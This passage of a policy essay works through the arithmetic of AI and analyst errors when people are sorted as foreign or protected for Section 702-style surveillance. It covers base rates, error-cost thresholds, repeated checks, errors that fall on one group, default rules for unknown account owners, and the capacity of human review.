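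The Federal Voting Assistance Program, a government office that helps Americans abroad to vote, estimated in its *Post-Election Voting Survey* that 3.3 million US citizens, including dual citizens, lived overseas in 2024. That is about one in every 2,400 people living outside the United States. An automated system that labelled everyone outside the country foreign, without looking at any evidence, would be 99.96 percent accurate but would misclassify all 3.3 million Americans.

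The number of Americans abroad is uncertain. FVAP's *State of the Overseas Voter* gave 4.4 million for 2022, which FVAP later revised to 3.2 million. *Overseas Voting*, a page by FAWCO, a federation of American women's clubs abroad, cites a State Department estimate of 8.7 million. Even with 8.7 million, the program that ignores all evidence would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

### Why the NSA's error rate does not transfer

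The Justice Department found that 0.4 percent of the NSA's targeting decisions were wrong. That is the share of "foreign" labels that were incorrect, in a pool made up largely of foreigners, so a developer can't assume that a model using the same methods would be wrong about 0.4 percent of Americans.

Suppose that 1 percent of the people NSA analysts consider are Americans, that everyone they wrongly label foreign is an American, and that they mistake 1 percent of foreigners for Americans (b). Out of 10,000 people, the analysts correctly label 9,801 as foreign. For 0.4 percent of their foreign labels to be wrong, they must also have given that label to about 39 of the 100 Americans. So a method that mislabels 39 percent of Americans could produce the published figure. If an agency used that method on a domestic pool of 10,000 people, 95 percent of them protected, it would label 3,705 protected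 people and 495 foreigners as foreign, and 88 percent of those labels would be wrong.

The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate, which the government has not published for the people analysts consider. It does publish one for people it monitors under individual court orders. ODNI's *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), the intelligence director's annual statistical report, counts 606 such targets in 2025, of whom 49, or 8.1 percent, were U.S. persons. If the NSA's pool had the same mix and 0.4 percent of its "foreign" labels were wrong, analysts would have mislabeled about 4.5 percent of the Americans in it. The same method, applied to the domestic pool, would then get 46 percent of its "foreign" labels wrong. That is much lower than 88 percent but still over a hundred times the published rate.

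### How sure a system should be

A threshold can be calculated from the harm each type of error does. Let q be the probability that someone is foreign, X the harm of an exclusion error, and I the harm of an inclusion error.

1. If the system treats the person as foreign, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected harm is (1 − q)·X.
2. If it treats the person as protected, it is wrong with probability q, so the expected harm is q·I.
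3. Treating the person as foreign does less harm on average only if (1 − q)·X is smaller than q·I.
4. Rearranging gives q > X / (X + I).

If exposing an American and shielding a foreigner are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. A 51 percent threshold makes sense for someone who thinks exposing an American is about 4 percent worse. A 90 percent threshold makes sense if they think it is 9 times as bad, and a 99 percent threshold if they think it is 99 times as bad.

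X depends on how the label is used. If a model only counts how often an account posts, exposing an American does little harm. If it maps her contacts and passes the map to an agency that can detain her, X is far larger and the threshold should be higher. An agency that uses one threshold for all its tools is therefore probably using the wrong one for some of them.

Critics of the reported 51 percent standard sometimes assume that it would make 49 percent of decisions wrong. That would be true only if every target sat exactly at the threshold. Most targets may be much clearer cases. Suppose analysts accept 10,000 people, and their confidence is well calibrated:

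| Confidence that the person is foreign | People | Expected Americans among them |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9,800 | 10 |
| 90% | 170 | 17 |
| 51% | 30 | 15 |

About 42 of the 10,000, or 0.4 percent, are Americans. This happens to match the Justice Department's result, so we can't tell from that result whether analysts used a 51 percent threshold.

In this example, raising the threshold to 60 percent would drop the bottom row, sparing 15 Americans but missing 15 more foreigners. Raising it to 95 percent would also drop the middle row, sparing another 17 Americans but missing another 153 foreigners, or nine for each American spared. An agency should make the first change if it thinks exposing an American is even slightly worse than missing a foreigner, and the second only if it thinks exposing an American is more than nine times as bad.

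### Repeated checks

People move, travel and naturalise, so a system that follows an account has to classify its owner repeatedly. Suppose each check has a 0.4 percent chance of labelling a particular American as foreign. This figure is borrowed from the Justice Department's review, where it measured something different. Over 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33 percent.

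Checks are often not independent, though. Claire, the dual national in Lyon, looks equally French every month, and Priya's Social Security code will be wrong at every check. Suppose a system checks 1,000 Americans 100 times each and makes 400 mistakes. With independent checks, about 330 people would be exposed, most of them once. If the system always repeated its first answer, only 4 people would be exposed, but at every check. The error rate is the same in both cases, so an agency that publishes only that rate doesn't show whether it has harmed many people briefly or a few permanently.

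If one "foreign" result is enough to open an account, frequent checks raise the risk of mistaking a citizen for a foreigner. Requiring two "foreign" results cuts the chance of a mistake from one in 250 to one in 62,500, but only if the results are independent, which they aren't when both checks use the same outdated record.

### Errors that fall on one group

If a system wrongly labelled 1 percent of citizens as foreigners, it would mislabel about 3.2 million of the 316 million citizens living in the United States. If those errors fell evenly, naturalised citizens would face the same 1 percent risk as other citizens. If they all fell on the 25.8 million naturalised citizens, that group's risk would be 12 percent. If naturalised citizens were ten times as likely as other citizens to be mislabelled, their risk would be about 5.8 percent, and the risk for other citizens would be about 0.6 percent.

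Treating language as a sign of foreignness is an obvious way to concentrate errors like this. The Migration Policy Institute reports that 73 million residents speak a language other than English at home. Even if all of the country's 24.4 million non-citizens were among them, two thirds of these speakers would be citizens. A filter that labelled them all foreign would therefore have a precision of at most 33 percent, even if it recognised languages perfectly. Under a rule for U.S. persons, the ceiling would be 16 percent.

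### Conversations with several people

Section 702's ban on collecting wholly domestic messages does not protect a conversation if even one participant seems to be abroad. If a system wrongly classifies 1 percent of people in the United States as being abroad, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misclassifies at least one participant in a conversation among k people in the United States is 1 − 0.99^k.

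| People in the conversation, all in the United States | Chance that at least one seems to be abroad |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |

The NSA couldn't collect the conversation for that reason alone, because it also needs a selector connected with a target. An AI model that profiles whole groups might not have that second requirement. In that case, a 100-member parents' chat at a Houston school would be more likely than not to lose its protection.

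A developer could reverse the rule and protect any conversation that includes at least one protected person. The system would then expose a chat with three Americans only if it mislabeled all three, which has a one-in-a-million chance at an error rate of 1 percent each. But the reversed rule would protect more foreigners. In a chat among 20 foreigners, an inclusion error rate of 1 percent would create an 18 percent chance that the system mistook at least one for an American and protected the whole chat. The rule would also protect a foreign target's conversations with Americans, which are often the ones an intelligence agency most wants.

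### Ten million accounts under four rules

Suppose an agency asks an AI model to profile the owners of 10 million accounts, who have the same mix of legal statuses as the country. About 9.28 million are citizens, 380,000 are green-card holders and 340,000 are neither. For 20 percent of each group, the model finds no useful evidence and returns "unknown." It classifies the rest with both error rates at 1 percent. These rates are generous to the model, since Germany's dialect software misclassifies well over 10 percent of speakers.

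The agency could adopt one of four rules. The first protects only citizens, and the second protects U.S. persons. Under both, the agency treats unknown owners as foreign, as the NSA's 2009 procedures did for people whose location was unknown. The third is also meant to protect U.S. persons, but it covers everyone the model has not shown to be foreign. The fourth forbids profiling anyone.

| Rule | Meant to protect | Protected in practice | Wrongly exposed | Wrongly shielded |
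|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 9.28 million | 7.36 million | 1.93 million | 5,800 |
| U.S. persons | 9.66 million | 7.65 million | 2.01 million | 2,700 |
| Everyone unless shown to be foreign | 9.66 million | 9.65 million | 77,000 | 71,000 |
| Everyone | 10 million | 10 million | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the wrongful exposure under the first two rules comes from the default. Of the 2.01 million U.S. persons exposed under the second rule, the model mislabelled 77,000 and had no evidence about the other 1.93 million. Cutting the exclusion error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would protect about 70,000 of them, while changing the default would protect 1.93 million.

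The default is so bad here because non-U.S. persons make up only 3.4 percent of the pool. With no other information about an account's owner, that share is the best estimate of q. By the threshold formula, treating the owner as foreign then makes sense only if shielding a foreigner is at least 28 times worse than exposing an American.

The answer is the opposite for accounts abroad. In a random 10 million accounts from the rest of the world, about 4,200 would belong to American citizens. Treating the unknowns as foreign would expose about 850 of them. Treating the unknowns as protected would cover those 850 but also about 2 million foreigners, or some 2,400 for each American. An agency would prefer that only if its threshold were above 99.9 percent. The NSA's default for people it knows to be abroad is therefore reasonable for large numbers of unknown people, even though it fails Claire.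 Using the same default on a mostly American pool would be a serious mistake.

### Citizens only, or U.S. persons?

The citizens-only rule produces slightly fewer wrongful exposures than the rule for U.S. persons, but it also deliberately exposes about 377,000 green-card holders. The table doesn't count these exposures as errors because the rule doesn't protect green-card holders, so a rule can always reduce its error count by protecting fewer people.

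The assumed 1 percent error rate is also too low for the citizens-only rule, which requires the model to distinguish naturalised citizens from green-card holders. People in both groups may have the same birthplace, surname, accent and relatives abroad. Naturalised citizens make up about two thirds of the two groups combined, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong about a third of the time if it called everyone a citizen and about two thirds of the time if it called everyone foreign. A rule protecting U.S. persons wouldn't require this distinction, because it covers both groups.

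Government labels would help with this, but they would need constant updating under either rule. According to the Migration Policy Institute, about 818,500 people naturalised in the 2024 fiscal year, and 783,800 people already in the country received green cards. In a pool of 10 million, a perfect list of citizens would therefore miss about 24,000 new citizens after a year without updates, and a perfect list of U.S. persons would miss about 23,000 new permanent residents.

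The third rule could be made stricter by having the model label someone foreign only if it finds direct evidence, such as a visa application. That might cut the exclusion error rate to 0.1 percent while raising the inclusion error rate to 30 percent. Wrongful exposures would then fall from 77,000 to about 7,700, and the number of wrongly shielded foreigners would rise from 71,000 to about 150,000. The agency would shield about one more foreigner for each American it spared, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks exposure is the worse error.

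Only the fourth rule does not require sorting people, so it produces no classification errors. It also stops the agency from profiling the 340,000 people who are not U.S. persons, including any who are working for a foreign government. Whether that loss is too great depends on what the agency would learn by profiling them.

### Does the law excuse reasonable mistakes?

Supporters of surveillance can reply that the law has never required perfect accuracy. Section 702 requires only a reasonable belief that a target is abroad. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board point out that all three federal appeals courts that have considered incidental collection found it lawful without a warrant.

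Those rulings don't fully support the argument, because they concern Americans who communicate with a correctly chosen foreign target. When a model labels an American as foreign, she is profiled herself, so the intrusion covers everything in her account, not just her messages to one foreigner.

Legal tolerance for mistakes also assumes that someone has made a decision about each person. ODNI says the government must decide on every selector individually and explain each decision in writing, with supporting facts. But a model that labels 10 million accounts overnight may produce only a score for each one.

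Whether a belief is reasonable depends partly on the pool. Under the third rule, 22 percent of the model's "foreign" labels are wrong, so an average label is 78 percent likely to be right. Acting on that label is defensible only if exposing an American is less than about three and a half times as bad as shielding a foreigner. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would need more evidence before acting on the label, even though the label is probably correct.

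### What does a shielded foreigner cost?

Intelligence officials have good reason to worry about inclusion errors. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff reported that 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA. Such information also helped stop ISIS-inspired plotters from attacking a concert in Europe. If a rule had mistakenly shielded one of them, that could have done more harm than profiling thousands of Americans.

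But I in the formula is the average harm across everyone the system wrongly shields, and very few foreigners are planning an attack. The NSA's targets in 2025 amounted to about one for every 22,000 people outside the United States. If foreigners in the domestic pool were equally likely to be targets, the 71,000 whom the third rule wrongly shields would include about three. Treating unknown owners as foreign would remove the shield from nearly all of those three, but it would also expose 1.93 million Americans, more than 600,000 for each target. Foreigners living in the country might well be more likely to be targets. If they were 100 times as likely, the rule would still expose over 6,000 Americans per target.

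The objection is much stronger for a particular account. If an informant says that the account's owner buys missile parts, I is large and the formula allows a lower threshold for that account, but it gives no reason to lower it for the other 9,999,999.

The government can also ask the surveillance court for an individual order to monitor a shielded foreigner if it has probable cause to think he is an agent of a foreign power, and there is an exception for emergencies. In 2025, 557 of the 606 targets of such orders were not U.S. persons. This route is slow, and an agency may not yet have enough evidence to use it. Shielding a foreigner therefore usually delays surveillance rather than permanently preventing it.

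### Could people check the labels?

An agency might accept a mediocre model if human reviewers corrected its mistakes. The FBI's searches for Americans provide some support for this. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff says each search now gets three reviews, one beforehand and two afterward. The Justice Department's inspector general found that most of the improper searches since the 2024 reforms came from administrative errors such as typos, as reported in Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). Before the reforms, many came from misunderstanding the rules.

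A reviewer can easily spot a typing error, though, because the correct spelling is usually somewhere in the file. Claire's file doesn't include her American birthplace, so a second person who reads it will probably reach the same wrong answer. Review therefore corrects carelessness much better than it corrects missing information.

The FBI's reviewers also have far less to read, because the number of searches fell by 87 percent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The government told the Board's staff that this was partly because employees found the paperwork burdensome, were tired of audits and feared punishment for mistakes. Review seems to have worked partly by discouraging people from searching. It wouldn't reduce a model's output in the same way, because a model doesn't get tired of audits.

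Official reports don't say how long a review takes. Suppose it takes ten minutes and a full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

| What people review | Number of reviews | Hours | Full-time reviewers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All FBI searches for Americans in 2025, three times each | 22,239 | 3,700 | 2 |
| All 10 million accounts, once | 10 million | 1.67 million | 926 |
| "Foreign" accounts under the U.S. persons rule, unknowns included | 2.35 million | 391,000 | 217 |
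| "Foreign" accounts under the third rule | 347,000 | 58,000 | 32 |
| "Foreign" accounts under the stricter version of the third rule | 198,000 | 33,000 | 18 |

If the agency gave 20 reviewers a year to check the 2.35 million accounts, they could spend 55 seconds on each. That is longer than the seven seconds the election officer in Kolkata had for each notice, but too short to look for a birth certificate. A hard case might take an hour instead of ten minutes, and using a second reviewer for each case would double every number in the last column.

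An agency that cut back its reviews might also think that its system had improved. During the pandemic, the Justice Department suspended its visits to FBI field offices for eight of twelve months, and the number of improper searches reported to it fell sharply. ODNI warned that the number might have fallen because violations were harder to find without the visits, which had uncovered many of them.

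Twenty reviewers could handle the stricter version of the third rule with a little time to spare. They would help most if they could consult records the model hadn't seen, such as passport files. If they corrected the labels of half of the 7,700 mislabelled Americans, about 3,900 would remain, compared with 2 million under the U.S. persons rule without review. Most of that improvement would come from the default and the requirement for direct evidence rather than from the review.
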